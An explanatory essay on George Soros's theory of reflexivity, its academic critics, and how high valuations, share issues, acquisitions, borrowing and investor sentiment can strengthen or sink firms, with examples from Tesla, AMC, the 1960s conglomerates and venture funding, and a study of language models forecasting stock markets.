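# Self-reinforcing investment in expected AI winners, and whether it could fund an AI-run enterprise

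## Soros's theory of reflexivity

Investors give money to companies they expect to dominate a market, and the money can make those companies more likely to dominate it. How much of a company's success can that loop produce? Would investors, lenders and suppliers fund an enterprise run by an AI system because it also seemed certain to dominate?

The best-known theory of the loop comes from George Soros, a hedge-fund manager who chose the philosopher Karl Popper as his tutor at the London School of Economics in the 1950s and published *The Alchemy of Finance* in 1987. In this loop, which he calls reflexivity, beliefs about a situation change the situation, which then changes the beliefs.

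A company can raise money from outsiders by borrowing or by selling shares. A loan obliges the company to pay fixed sums on fixed dates however business goes, and the lender can go to court if it doesn't. A share is part ownership of the company. It entitles its holder to a portion of the profit left after everyone else has been paid, with no promise of repayment. If a company has 100 million shares and the latest one sold for $20, its valuation is $2 billion, although nobody has paid that much for it. Its fundamentals are what it can earn and what it owns. The company receives money when it sells new shares, in the primary market, but not when investors trade existing shares with one another, in the secondary market. So if the share price doubles to $40 on a stock exchange, the valuation rises by $2 billion but the company receives no money. Soros's theory describes how such a rise can still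 change the company.

### Beliefs that alter their object

In his 2013 essay *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros starts from two propositions. The first, fallibility, is that people who take part in a situation can know individual facts about it, but their view of the whole is always biased or inconsistent. The second, reflexivity, is that people act on these imperfect views, and their actions change the situation.

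Soros argues that thinking has two functions. In the cognitive function, people try to understand the world, and causation runs from the world to the mind. In the manipulative function (he means "intentional" more than "underhand"), they try to change the world to their advantage, and causation runs from the mind to the world. When both operate at once, they interfere with each other. An investor cannot judge a company as a fixed object, because investors' judgements affect how it fares. In *The Soros Lectures*, Soros (2010) compares two sentences. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, while "This is a revolutionary moment" may become true if enough people believe it and act accordingly. "This company is going to own the market" is closer to the second.

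Soros does not claim to have originated the idea, and he names his forerunners. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared financial markets to a beauty contest in which the entrants have to guess which face will be the most popular. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy. The standard example is a run on a sound bank, which fails because depositors who expect it to fail withdraw their money. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose warning helped to bring about what it warned of.

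The voting in Keynes's contest doesn't change the faces, but the run on Merton's bank ruins it. Mere overpricing is like the contest. If a fad doubles a firm's share price while the firm goes on making the same goods for the same customers with the same cash, the price falls back when the fad passes, leaving some traders richer and others poorer. The episode becomes reflexive only if the price changes the firm, for example because the firm sells new shares while the price is high and builds a factory it could not otherwise have afforded. Soros complains that behavioural economists, who study systematic errors of judgement, have looked at how people misprice assets but neglected how mispricing affects the fundamentals. He thinks it most commonly does so through borrowing and the issue of new shares, and says that a company issuing shares at inflated prices can raise its earnings per share,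 "at least for a while".

He then distinguishes negative feedback, which brings beliefs closer to the facts, from positive feedback, which moves them further away. In negative feedback, for example, investors who expect too much correct the price when the results disappoint them. If nothing else disturbs the process, it may end in equilibrium, with views matching reality. Most economic theory treats this state as normal, but Soros sees it as an extreme case. Positive feedback cannot go on forever, he argues, because views eventually stray so far from the facts that people have to recognise the error.

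That is narrower than the ordinary use of "positive feedback", in which a change causes more change in the same direction. It also leaves out the outcome of most interest for an expected winner, in which the money investors put into a firm because they expect it to win helps it win. Soros admits that this may happen when he writes that perceptions can lead to actions "which change reality to match perceptions", but most of his cases are loops that reinforce themselves at first and defeat themselves later. He explains how belief can strengthen a firm but says rather little about when the belief comes true.

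### The course of a boom

Soros argues that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. His simplest example is a property boom. The trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of houses as collateral (property a lender can seize if the borrower stops paying) doesn't depend on how freely lenders lend. Soros describes this case briefly and charts the stages of a boom separately, but the two are broadly consistent.

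At first, borrowing gets cheaper and sales pick up without anyone recognising a trend. The trend accelerates when people notice it and buy because of it. House prices rise, fewer borrowers default, and lenders take the good repayment record as evidence that their loans are safe. They relax their standards, more buyers get loans, and prices rise again. The figures each lender sees are real, but the lenders don't realise that their own lending produced them.

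A period of testing may follow, in which earnings or expectations waver, for example because interest rates rise or sales are weak for a season. Many booms presumably end at this stage and do little harm. If the trend survives, both the trend and the misconception grow stronger, because lenders who kept lending now look shrewd and cautious lenders have lost business. People become so convinced that a setback in earnings no longer changes their minds. The gap between expectations and reality widens until what Soros calls the moment of truth, when reality can no longer sustain the exaggerated expectations and people recognize the bias.

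Prices need not collapse at that point. In the twilight period, people keep taking part in the boom after they have stopped believing in it, and inertia sustains the trend. Soros quotes Chuck Prince, the former head of Citigroup: "We're still dancing." The reversal comes when the trend turns down and prices lose their last support. Credit is at its peak by then, so the crash is violent. Borrowers have to sell, which lowers property values and weakens the collateral behind the remaining loans, so more borrowers have to sell. The loop that built the boom now runs in reverse, and faster, because debt forces people to act. Eventually the pessimism also goes too far, earnings stabilise and prices recover somewhat.

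Lending can reinforce itself without collateral. In the 1970s banks lent oil exporters' deposits to countries such as Brazil, and judged their creditworthiness by ratios such as debt to national income. The inflow of credit improved the ratios, which encouraged more lending. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, raised interest rates in 1980, and the bubble burst in 1982. The lenders had treated the ratios as independent measures of the borrowers, although their own loans were changing them. Anyone who judges a company by figures that its investors' money has improved can make the same mistake.

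### Objections

Economists largely ignored Soros's theory until the financial crisis of 2008. In 2013 the *Journal of Economic Methodology* opened a symposium with Soros's essay. The Oxford Martin School's *Soros and academics debate reflexivity and economics* reports that the editors invited 18 scholars to respond. Soros makes his case in the essay, which anticipates several of the complaints, and in a postscript he added after a workshop with the contributors.

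One complaint is that the theory is obvious. Bronk (2014), in *Reflexivity unpacked*, breaks it into parts, among them self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty, and finds that other scholars have already analysed each part well. Caldwell, in *George Soros: Hayekian?*, finds many of the same views in the economist Friedrich Hayek. Outside the symposium, Ehnts and Carrión Álvarez (2013), in *The theory of reflexivity*, observe that *The Alchemy of Finance* was read in business schools and not in economics departments. Soros replies that critics who call his propositions obvious are right, "but only up to a point", because he is asking why economists left something so commonsensical out of their theories, not claiming a discovery. That seems a fair answer, but common sense can't establish how large the effect is. Bronk's more interesting criticism is that Soros pays little attention to the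 shared stories and models that lead many people to make the same mistake at once. Shared stories are a large part of the phenomenon in the case of a perceived winner, a firm that most investors expect to dominate.

A second group says that economics can already handle reflexivity. Guala (2013), in *Reflexivity and equilibria*, argues that simple models with multiple equilibria or informational cascades describe such feedback without a revolution in theory. A situation has multiple equilibria when more than one outcome is consistent with everyone behaving sensibly. Each depositor at Merton's bank, for example, is right to do what all the others do, whether that is staying calm or running. In an informational cascade, people who each hold a little private evidence watch what others chose before them, and after a few identical choices they reasonably ignore their own evidence and follow.

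Soros's essay attacks the assumption that everyone's views converge on a single correct set of expectations. This objection applies to much of textbook finance but hardly to Guala, whose models have several. Davis (2013), in *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, has a better reply to the cascade models. People in those models swap private information for public information while their preferences stay fixed, so the models cover only the cognitive function, one of the two in Soros's theory. That reply does not apply to the bank run, where the depositors' actions destroy the bank, so Guala looks right on this point. He and Soros disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, because Guala concedes that neither the people involved nor the theorists always have the information to tell which equilibria exist or where the tipping points lie, and this ignorance is close to what Soros means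 by fallibility.

The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. In *Reflections on Soros*, Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013) point out that trying to learn from failed conjectures in Soros's world raises what philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. A prediction rests on several hypotheses together, so when it fails, nobody can say for certain which of them was wrong. If prices fall after an investor bets on a boom, the investor can't be certain whether this is the test, the reversal, or a sign that there was never a self-reinforcing trend.

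Soros concedes that his theory is "pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards", as is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that markets tend toward equilibrium and stray from it only at random. He claims only that his theory explains and predicts better. He offers his trading record as evidence, but acknowledges that his method worked for him in public markets and failed in private companies, whose shares are hard to trade. One man's record cannot settle much, but his failure in private companies is relevant here because investors in young technology companies mostly hold shares of that kind.

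Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, defends the theory by distinguishing forecasts from predictions. Darwin could not forecast which species would evolve next, but his theory predicted that very old rocks would contain fossils, and researchers found them a century later. Beinhocker argues that Soros similarly cannot forecast when a crash will happen but does predict the phases of a bubble. However, Soros also allows negative feedback to abort a boom at any stage, so few price charts could contradict the predicted sequence.

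### Markets in the laboratory

Laboratory markets give a cleaner test. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, describes experiments in which six people forecast a price over 50 rounds and a computer then works out the actual price from their average forecast. The participants do not know the rule. In one version it is

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60),

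plus a small random shock. The other version has a minus sign in place of the first plus. Under either rule there is only one price, 60, at which the forecasters turn out exactly right. But suppose that their average forecast is 80. Under the first rule the price comes out at about 79, and everybody feels nearly vindicated. Under the second it comes out at about 41, and everybody has to think again.

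The results followed that logic. With the minus sign (negative feedback), the price settled at 60 within about ten rounds. With the plus sign, the forecasters agreed with one another within two or three rounds, but on a wrong price, and the market kept swinging around 60 without settling. In a related experiment, participants forecast the price of a share whose fundamental value, again 60, they could have calculated from figures they were given. One group, with no computerised traders to pull the price back, pushed it above 900, close to the experimenters' ceiling of 1,000, before it crashed.

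Hommes sees a strong degree of reflexivity in these markets. They show that people will quickly agree on a wrong price when their forecasts nearly bring that price about. But the experimenters fixed the share's value at 60, and no forecast could change what it paid out. Under Soros's distinction this is overpricing, because beliefs and price affect each other but not the underlying asset. The experiments did not test whether price can affect earnings, and the whole case for an expected winner depends on that step.

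### Participants that are not human

Soros confined reflexivity to situations with thinking participants, and concluded that the social sciences need their own methods. Philosophers in the symposium questioned this. Rosenberg (2013), in *Reflexivity, uncertainty and the unity of science*, replies that predators and prey shape each other's evolution in much the same circular way without intending to. Notturno (2013), in *Soros and Popper*, doubts that reflexivity needs a special method, and thinks that Soros has misread Popper, their common teacher.

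Beinhocker's definition of a reflexive system does not mention thinking. It requires agents that have goals, can perceive and act on their surroundings, and revise their picture of the world as they go. The surroundings must also be too complicated for the agents to learn reliably. A thermostat is not reflexive, because its rule never changes. The share-trading programs that hedge funds use arguably qualify, and have created a reflexive market of their own. Soros came to accept some of this, agreeing in his postscript that Beinhocker is right to study a spectrum of systems instead of reserving reflexivity for human society.

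If software can be a participant, knowing the theory might help it trade better. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) tested three language models on two episodes in the US stock market: the dot-com bubble (1996 to 2001) and the global financial crisis (2004 to 2009). For each of the 72 months in an episode, a model received the preceding 36 or 60 months of data and predicted whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall next. Park removed the dates and rescaled the figures to make it harder for the models to recall what had happened.

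The instructions came in four versions, each adding to the last. The first gave only price data, the second added company earnings, the third explained the two functions and the loop between prices and fundamentals, and the fourth explained how the loop works at each stage of a boom. All four included a seven-stage version of Soros's sequence, so every model had some of his theory, and the comparison measures only what explaining the stages adds to listing them.

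| Share of months called correctly, both episodes | 36 months of data, prices only | 36 months, full theory | 60 months of data, prices only | 60 months, full theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 50.7% | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.2% | 56.9% | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% | 56.9% | 54.9% | 59.0% |

Gemini did a little better with the theory, Claude did not benefit consistently, and the theory helped or hurt GPT-5's results depending on how much history it had. Park interprets this unevenness as a sign that each model has its own prior assumptions about markets, and suggests that GPT-5 needs the longer record to detect a bias building up.

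Chance is a plausible alternative explanation for GPT-5's improvement from 52.8% to 59.0%. The difference is nine more correct months out of 144, and in a sample of that size luck alone moves a score by about four percentage points either way. The 59% figure is also the highest of 24 such scores. A coin toss is also a low standard, because stock indices rise in more months than they fall, so a forecaster who always said "up" would usually beat it.

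Park also calculated the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much the returns vary, for a strategy of holding the index when the model's outlook was positive and cash when it was not. Holding the index throughout scored 0.35. GPT-5 with the full theory and 60 months of data scored highest, at 0.44. Claude, given earnings figures but no account of the loop, came second with 0.43.

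In the dot-com years, no version did as well as buying and holding the index. Models that learned why the market was overvalued tended to become pessimistic too soon, as human traders often have, while prices kept rising. The theory helped more consistently in the financial crisis, when falling asset prices visibly damaged the banks. This contrast fits Soros's own account, since he never claimed to know when a boom would turn. But the evidence comes from one bubble and one credit crisis in a single country, and Park chose both because a boom and a bust had occurred. Without ordinary years for comparison, it is unclear how often a model given Soros's theory would see a bubble where there was none.

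## How a high valuation strengthens a firm

A real firm, unlike the share in Hommes's experiments, can benefit from investors' enthusiasm. While its share price is high, it can sell new shares or use them to buy other companies, borrow on better terms, and pay staff partly in shares. Customers and suppliers may also take the price as a sign that the firm will last. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) argue in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* that stock-market trading can affect a firm, even though it moves no money into it, by changing the decisions of people who run the firm or deal with it.

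### Selling new shares

Suppose a firm is truly worth $100 million and has 10 million shares. Each share is worth $10, but investors pay $20 because they expect the firm to win its market. The firm sells 5 million new shares at that price and receives $100 million in cash. It is now worth $200 million, spread over 15 million shares, or $13.33 a share.

The business has not improved yet, but the old shareholders have gained $3.33 on each of their 10 million shares, about $33 million in all. The new shareholders have lost the same total, because they paid $20 for shares worth $13.33. The firm would have had to sell 10 million shares, or half of the enlarged company, to raise the same cash at a fair price of $10, instead of the third it sold at $20.

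What happens next depends on how the firm spends the money.

| The $100 million becomes an asset worth | Firm's true value | Value per share | Old shareholders (had $10) | New shareholders (paid $20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $140 million | $9.33 | lose | lose |
| $50 million | $150 million | $10.00 | break even | lose |
| $100 million | $200 million | $13.33 | gain | lose |
| $200 million | $300 million | $20.00 | gain | break even |

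The new shareholders will be right that a share is worth $20 only if the firm turns each dollar they invested into two. The old shareholders come out ahead even if the managers waste almost half of that money. They would gain more if the managers left it in the bank, but they have little reason to object to a mediocre factory, because the new shareholders overpaid for the shares that funded it.

Selling shares at a high valuation fails if the firm waits too long. Announcing a sale can also lower the share price, because investors know that managers like to sell when they think their shares are overpriced. A firm that already has plenty of cash, such as the electric-car maker Tesla, benefits less from selling.

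Tesla sold new shares three times in 2020. In February it announced an offering of about $2 billion, with an option for the banks to buy up to $300 million more, according to the text that Teslarati published. It completed a second sale, of $5.0 billion before commissions, on 4 September (Tesla, 2020). A third sale, in December, raised about $4.99 billion after costs (Tesla, 2021).

That makes roughly $12 billion, and raising it diluted existing shareholders only slightly. Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2020) lists 181 million shares in February 2020, equivalent to 907 million after the company split each share into five that August. By February 2021 there were 960 million, according to an amended report from Tesla (2021). The number of shares had grown by less than 6%, including any issued for other reasons. In mid-2019, the shares held by outside investors were worth $31.5 billion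 in total. Raising $12 billion at that price would have increased the number of those shares by more than a third.

It is less clear whether the money made Tesla a better company. Electrek pointed out that Tesla tied none of the three share sales to a specific project, unlike its earlier ones. In the annual report, Tesla said it had "opportunistically strengthened our liquidity", and that its operations were already bringing in more cash than it spent on factories and equipment. It planned to spend $4.5 billion to $6 billion a year on factories and equipment for three years, so the share sales could have paid for at least two years of that spending. Early in 2021 it also put $1.5 billion into bitcoin, which suggests it was not short of money for factories.

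Tesla's high valuation may have mattered more in earlier years. Terovitis and Vladimirov (2023), in *How Financial Markets Create Superstars*, write that speculators drove up Tesla's price despite years of production difficulties, "arguably helping the firm attract" the money and people that transformed it. This effect is hard to confirm because we can't observe how Tesla would have done with a lower share price.

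The valuation did last. Outside investors' shares were worth $161 billion in mid-2020 and $541 billion a year later, as Tesla (2022) reported. Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) gives a figure of $550 billion for mid-2024, although this includes some large shareholders whom the earlier figures leave out.

The cinema chain AMC needed the money far more. The pandemic had closed its theatres and brought it close to bankruptcy. In 2021 small investors, many of them encouraging each other in internet forums, drove up its share price. By mid-May AMC had sold 43 million new shares for $428 million, or about $10 each. In the first three days of June it sold another 20 million for $818 million, or about $41 each, though its cinemas and debts were much the same as in May. In the prospectus for the last of these sales, AMC warned buyers that they could lose all or much of their investment.

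The share buyers' money helped AMC avoid bankruptcy and keep running its cinemas, but its share price sank. By August 2023, when AMC merged every ten shares into one, anyone who had bought in that last June sale had lost more than nine-tenths of the purchase price.

### Buying companies with shares

A firm can buy another business by giving its owners shares instead of cash. Soros first illustrated his theory in 1987 with the conglomerate boom of the late 1960s, when companies grew by buying unrelated businesses this way. Investors judged a conglomerate by its earnings per share, and it used its shares to buy more earnings.

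For example, a conglomerate with 10 million shares might earn $10 million, or $1.00 a share. Investors expect fast growth and pay 30 times earnings, so each share costs $30. A slower-growing manufacturer also earns $10 million, but investors value it at only 10 times earnings, or $100 million. The conglomerate buys it with 3.33 million new shares. The combined firm earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share. Earnings per share have risen by half, although neither business has become more profitable.

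If investors simply added the two firms' old valuations together, the combined firm would be worth $400 million and its shares would stay at $30. But if they take the 50% rise in earnings per share as proof of good management and keep paying 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45 and the valuation to $600 million. The conglomerate can then do the same with a target twice as large.

| | Total earnings | Shares | Earnings per share | Price at 30 times earnings |
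|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any purchase | $10 million | 10 million | $1.00 | $30.00 |
| After buying a firm that earns $10 million | $20 million | 13.33 million | $1.50 | $45.00 |
| After buying a firm that earns $20 million | $40 million | 17.78 million | $2.25 | $67.50 |

The conglomerate's shareholders gain real value at someone else's expense. If 10 times earnings is the right price for both businesses, a share in the conglomerate was truly worth $10 before the first purchase and $15 after it. The manufacturer's owners gave up a business worth $100 million for shares worth $50 million. They can escape the loss by selling those shares immediately for $30 each, which passes the loss to the buyers.

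To keep earnings per share growing by half with each purchase, the conglomerate has to buy a firm twice as big as the last, so the tenth would have to earn $5.12 billion. Well before that, growth slows and investors stop paying 30 times earnings. At 10 times earnings, the shares in the table's last row fall from $67.50 to $22.50, and the conglomerate can no longer raise its earnings per share by buying an ordinary business.

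According to TIME's *MERGERS*, many conglomerates fell apart after share prices collapsed in 1969 and inflation and recession followed. Soros says that problems managers had hidden emerged and earnings collapsed. The president of Ogden Corporation, one of the conglomerates, told him, "I have no audience to play to."

Klein (2001), in *Were the Acquisitive Conglomerates Inefficient?*, compared 36 large conglomerates with independent firms in the same industries from 1966 to 1974. The conglomerates did not sell at a discount in the 1960s, but by the early 1970s they were less valuable and less profitable than the independent firms. Klein disputes the usual view that they were inefficient all along. However, Soros would also expect good valuations in the 1960s, and the weak profits afterwards are harder to reconcile with the idea that the conglomerates' acquisitions had built better businesses.

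Even a brief rise in its share price can help a buyer that pays in stock. A study on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012) looks at the few weeks in which two merging firms settle how many of the buyer's shares to exchange for each of the target's. If the conglomerate's price were $33 instead of $30 in those weeks, it could pay its $100 million with 3.03 million shares instead of 3.33 million. It would keep that saving even if the price fell back the next month, so managers have a reason to release good news during those weeks.

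### Borrowing

A lender gets no share of a firm's success, so it wants to know how much value the firm could lose before the loan was in danger. Shareholders absorb losses first, and the market value of their shares is a convenient measure of that cushion. Suppose a bank will lend a quarter of a firm's valuation. The firm from the first example, truly worth $100 million but valued at $200 million, can borrow $50 million instead of $25 million. The bank thinks the firm could lose three-quarters of its value before the loan was at risk, when losing half of its true value would be enough.

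A firm's share price may affect even lenders who never look at it. Bond and colleagues note that share prices influence credit-rating agencies, which grade borrowers' reliability, and that these grades have a large effect on how much a firm can borrow.

A high share price can also help a firm reduce its debt. Convertible notes are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a price set in advance, so the exchange becomes attractive once the market price is higher. Tesla reported more early exchanges as its shares rose in 2020. Its agreements required it to settle them in cash, shares or both, and any debt it settled in shares was removed without spending cash.

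A rising share price can help a firm raise money and expand even when its accounts are fraudulent, as it did for the German payments company Wirecard. The *Financial Times* had been publishing articles about Wirecard's accounts since 2015. Terovitis and Vladimirov recount that the company still secured a €150 million loan from Deutsche Bank, raised €900 million from the Japanese investment group SoftBank and doubled its staff between 2016 and 2019.

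Borrowing is still the most dangerous way to use a high valuation. If the share price falls, a firm that sold shares keeps the money it raised, but a firm that borrowed has to repay its loans. Lenders are least willing to renew those loans once the high valuation that reassured them is gone.

### Staff, customers and suppliers

An engineer who could earn $200,000 elsewhere might accept $100,000 in cash and 5,000 shares at $20. The firm then needs only half the cash, and if the shares are really worth $10 each, it has hired the engineer for pay worth $150,000. Some people will also join a firm mainly because they expect it to win. Terovitis and Vladimirov give the example of Theranos, whose high valuation helped it attract more than 800 highly skilled employees even though its blood-testing technology did not work. Recruits to the office-rental company WeWork believed that "it was going to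 be a rocket ship".

If the share price falls, the same pay package is worth less, and the employees with the best offers elsewhere are likely to leave first. To make up the lost pay, the firm has to issue more shares at the lower price, which reduces the other shareholders' stake in the company.

Paying managers in shares can also change what the firm does. Tesla's 2018 award to its chief executive had 12 instalments, each of which required the company to meet one target for market value and another for operations. He earned several in 2020, partly because the market value rose so fast. Bond and colleagues warn that if a price mostly reflects noise, a manager whose pay depends on it has little reason to work at improving the business. In some of the models they review, managers who want a high share price ignore their own better information and follow the strategy that investors expect.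 Managers of a perceived winner could therefore follow investors' idea of how to win, even when they know better.

Customers and suppliers usually own no shares, but they depend on the firm's survival. A hospital that buys a scanner needs years of repairs and spare parts, and a supplier may have to build a production line that is useless for any other customer. In *Feedback from Stock Prices to Cash Flows*, Subrahmanyam and Titman (2001) assume that customers, employees and suppliers learn about the firm's prospects from its share price, and that each of them is more willing to deal with the firm if the others do. In their model, a small movement in the price can set off a cascade, as some of them start or stop dealing with the firm and others follow.

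For example, suppose a firm's shares stand at $20 and it has five suppliers. The most nervous will leave if the price drops below $20, the next if it drops below $19, and so on down to $16. Each departure makes the firm worth $1 less per share. An investor who needs cash sells some shares, and the price slips to $19.90. The first supplier leaves, which takes the price to $18.90, so the second leaves too. When all five have gone, the shares are worth $14.90, about a quarter less than before, even though there was no bad news about the firm. A small rise could bring suppliers in one after another in the same way.

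In Subrahmanyam and Titman's model, investors are fully rational, and suppliers are right to leave when others do, like the depositors at Merton's bank. But the chain of departures depends on how much suppliers rely on the share price to judge the firm. A supplier who has read the firm's order book would probably ignore a ten-cent dip, so the effect should be strongest for young firms with little other evidence of their prospects.

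### Traders who gain by moving the price

If a price can change a firm, somebody may be able to profit by moving the price. Hirshleifer, Subrahmanyam and Titman (2002), in *Feedback and the Success of Irrational Investors*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, show how people could do so by accident. Their model has a listed firm and a private partner whose products sell together, as computers and software do. The partner uses the listed firm's share price to estimate demand and invests more when the estimate is higher. Its investment makes the listed firm more valuable:

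payoff of the listed firm = θ + ε + k × (estimate of θ from the share price)

Here θ is underlying demand, ε is unforeseeable luck, and k is how much each dollar of the partner's investment adds to the listed firm's payoff.

Now a group of investors buys because of a signal unrelated to demand (solar flares are one of the paper's examples). Some buy early and others late. The dealers who set the price can't tell the early orders from those of traders who know θ, so they raise the price. It rises again when the others buy. The partner sees the high price, concludes that demand is strong and invests more, which gives the listed firm a higher payoff than it would otherwise have had.

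The early buyers profit on average. The latecomers lose, because they overpay even for the improved firm. In a simplified version, in which the early buyers sell when the latecomers arrive, the group as a whole makes money if

k > (1 − 2M) / M,

where M is the early buyers' portion of the group and is less than one half. If 40% of the group are early, each dollar that the partner invests has to add more than 50 cents to the listed firm's payoff. If only 10% are early, it has to add more than $8. Without any feedback (k = 0) the group always loses.

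The model works only if the misguided investors share a mistake that others cannot foresee. It also needs some traders who know θ, because the dealers would otherwise ignore the orders. The paper's most striking result is that misguided investors can earn more than well-informed ones. In the fuller model's numerical example, however, this requires a k of about 12, and few partnerships can be so productive that $1 from one side adds $12 to the other. A much smaller k is enough for the more modest result, that shared enthusiasm can raise a firm's value enough to justify part of its higher price. Even then, the partner is investing on worse information, so its projects are worth less on average.

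Khanna and Sonti (2004), in *Value creating stock manipulation*, consider large traders who deliberately push up a firm's share price. They assume that a higher price makes the firm more valuable, because the firm can buy larger companies with its shares and its managers take the price as a sign of better prospects. The trader can profit only by already owning some of the stock. Suppose a trader with 1 million shares buys 50,000 more and overpays by $1 each, or $50,000 in total. If the higher price leads to an acquisition that adds 10 cents to the value of every share, the trader gains $100,000 on the original holding. A trader who started with no shares would gain only $5,000 on the new ones and lose money overall.

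Khanna and Sonti conclude that this kind of manipulation makes firms more valuable, but their model assumes that a higher share price helps the firm. The conglomerates of the 1960s had high share prices and made many acquisitions, but their later profits do not suggest that the acquisitions were good.

*Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) examines the opposite strategy, short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and later buys them back to return them, making a profit if the price has fallen. Goldstein and Guembel assume that managers learn from the share price when deciding whether to invest. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain $60 million or lose $40 million, so it is worth $10 million on average. A trader who knows nothing about the project sells the firm's shares short. The managers see the price fall, suspect that somebody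 has bad news about the project, and cancel it. The cancellation makes the firm $10 million poorer on average, and the trader buys the shares back for less.

In this model, uninformed traders can profit by selling a firm's shares but not by buying them. A trader who drives the price up without information may persuade the managers to invest too much, and is then left holding shares in a firm that has wasted money. Selling is profitable only when it can stop the project, which is most likely if the project is no more than moderately attractive, its outcome is very uncertain and the managers expect traders to know something they don't.

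Bond and colleagues describe a different problem for short sellers who have real bad news. If their selling alerts managers to a bad project and the managers drop it, the firm becomes more valuable and the short sellers lose part of their profit. Some may therefore choose not to sell, which would keep an overpriced firm overpriced for longer. *Price Informativeness and Corporate Investment* models how managers can also discourage manipulation by buying back the firm's shares, which signals that they think well of its prospects.

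In Goldstein and Guembel's model, the firm pays for its project out of its own profits. Terovitis and Vladimirov show that this assumption matters a great deal. In their model, the firm has no money and has to attract outsiders, such as employees or investors, by offering them part of its future value. The outsiders judge the firm by its share price and can't tell a good firm from a bad one with an inflated price.

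Suppose that a good firm has a 60% chance of becoming a star worth $100 million and a poor firm has a 20% chance. A firm that doesn't become a star is worth nothing. A team of engineers will join either firm for a stake worth $10 million on average. If the engineers could tell the firms apart, the good one could hire them for a sixth of its shares, while the poor one would have to offer half. If they can't, and the two kinds of firm are equally common, they ask for a quarter of the shares at either. That quarter is worth $15 million at the good firm and $5 million at the poor one, which averages to the $10 million they require. The poor firm therefore pays half of what it would if the engineers knew it was poor.

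This discount is why buying without information can be profitable. A speculator who pushes up the price of a firm that turns out to be poor loses less than expected, because the firm has improved by hiring good people cheaply. The published version, Terovitis and Vladimirov (2026), finds that even small speculators who own none of the stock beforehand can profit. They need an ordinary market, because in a hot one the shares already cost too much, and in a cold one no plausible amount of buying will convince the outsiders. The firm must also pay in shares or in some other way that depends on its success, since people on a fixed wage have no reason in this model to care about the share price.

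The better firm pays the engineers $5 million more than it would if they could tell it was the better one. If it cannot afford to, they go to work for the other firm.

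## When the expectation of winning makes a firm win

Unlike Tesla in 2020, a young firm without profits needs investors' money even to pay wages. It usually raises this money in rounds, each enough for a year or two. Much of it comes from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them when a bigger company buys the firm or it lists on a stock exchange. If the money runs out and nobody provides more, the firm closes, however good its product. An investor therefore has to judge the firm and also guess what other investors will think of it next year.

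### Financing risk

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Douglas Leone of the venture firm Sequoia wrote to a partner that any company with less than a year's cash was in trouble. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) quotes the email and develops a theory of financing risk, the risk that a sound firm fails because later investors decline to fund its next stage.

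In their model, a firm needs a fixed sum for each period. It may then fail, be bought by another company, or get inconclusive results and need the same sum again. Investors are rational, and together they always have enough money for every worthwhile project. They can all see whether the market's mood is good or bad. The mood doesn't affect the firm's technology, but investors use it to guess whether others will pay for the next round.

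Pessimism about future funding can make a firm fail only if it reduces what today's investor can earn. Suppose each round costs $1 and has an even chance of paying $4. An investor who expects no further rounds still gains $1 on average by funding this one. Next year's investor would reason the same way and fund the next round, so the pessimism would prove wrong. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, pessimism reduces the investor's earnings by lowering the firm's sale price, because a buyer offers less for a company that has no other options. They add that nervous employees or hesitant customers could have the same effect.

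Their charts assume that each round costs 100. There is a 50% chance that a buyer appears, a 20% chance that the firm fails, and a 30% chance that it needs another round. The buyer pays 300 if other investors are willing to fund the firm and 100 if they aren't. A mood, good or bad, has an 80% chance of lasting into the next period, and investors require a return of 10%.

| What investors expect | Value of the firm, after paying for this round |
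|---|---|
| Others will fund it in any mood | +50 |
| Others will fund it only in a good mood, and the mood is good | +23 |
| Others will fund it only in a good mood, and the mood is bad | −35 |

In the last row, a buyer would pay 140 on average (usually 100, occasionally 300). Since a buyer appears only half the time and a period later, the possible sale is worth about 64 today. The chance of surviving until the mood improves adds 1. An investor would be paying 100 for something worth 65, and is right to refuse as long as everyone else refuses. But if everyone ignored the mood, the firm would be worth 50 more than the round costs, and they would be right to invest. Rational investors could produce either outcome with the same technology. This resembles the run on Merton's bank, except that the depositors act all at once and the investors act one after another.

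The problem affects firms that are worth funding when investors are optimistic but not when they are pessimistic. These firms tend to need expensive funding rounds and to sell for little when money is scarce. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think this is why investors in biotechnology and clean energy worry more about financing risk than investors in consumer websites do.

A richer investor doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a fund has enough for two rounds and the mood turns bad after the first. The fund has already spent the first 100, and spending the second would still buy something worth only 65, so it stops, just as a newcomer would. The same reasoning, worked backwards, applies to a fund with enough for three rounds or ten. The exception is an investor who never needs other investors. If a round costs $5 million and money earns 10% per period, such an investor needs $50 million, enough for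 the income alone to pay for every round.

A binding promise to pay for the next round even when investors are pessimistic helps, because the buyer can't count on the firm running out of money and offers the full 300. But such a promise usually holds even if the technology fails, because a court can't easily tell a bad market from a bad project, and founders like to keep going. Committing the second 100 in advance wastes about 18 on average, in today's money, if the chance of failure is 20%, and about 45 if it is 50%. Investors can pay for a whole coal-fired power station at the start because the technology is proven, but they need to fund a new kind of biofuel plant in stages and see how each stage turns out, which leaves the plant exposed to every change in investor sentiment along the way.

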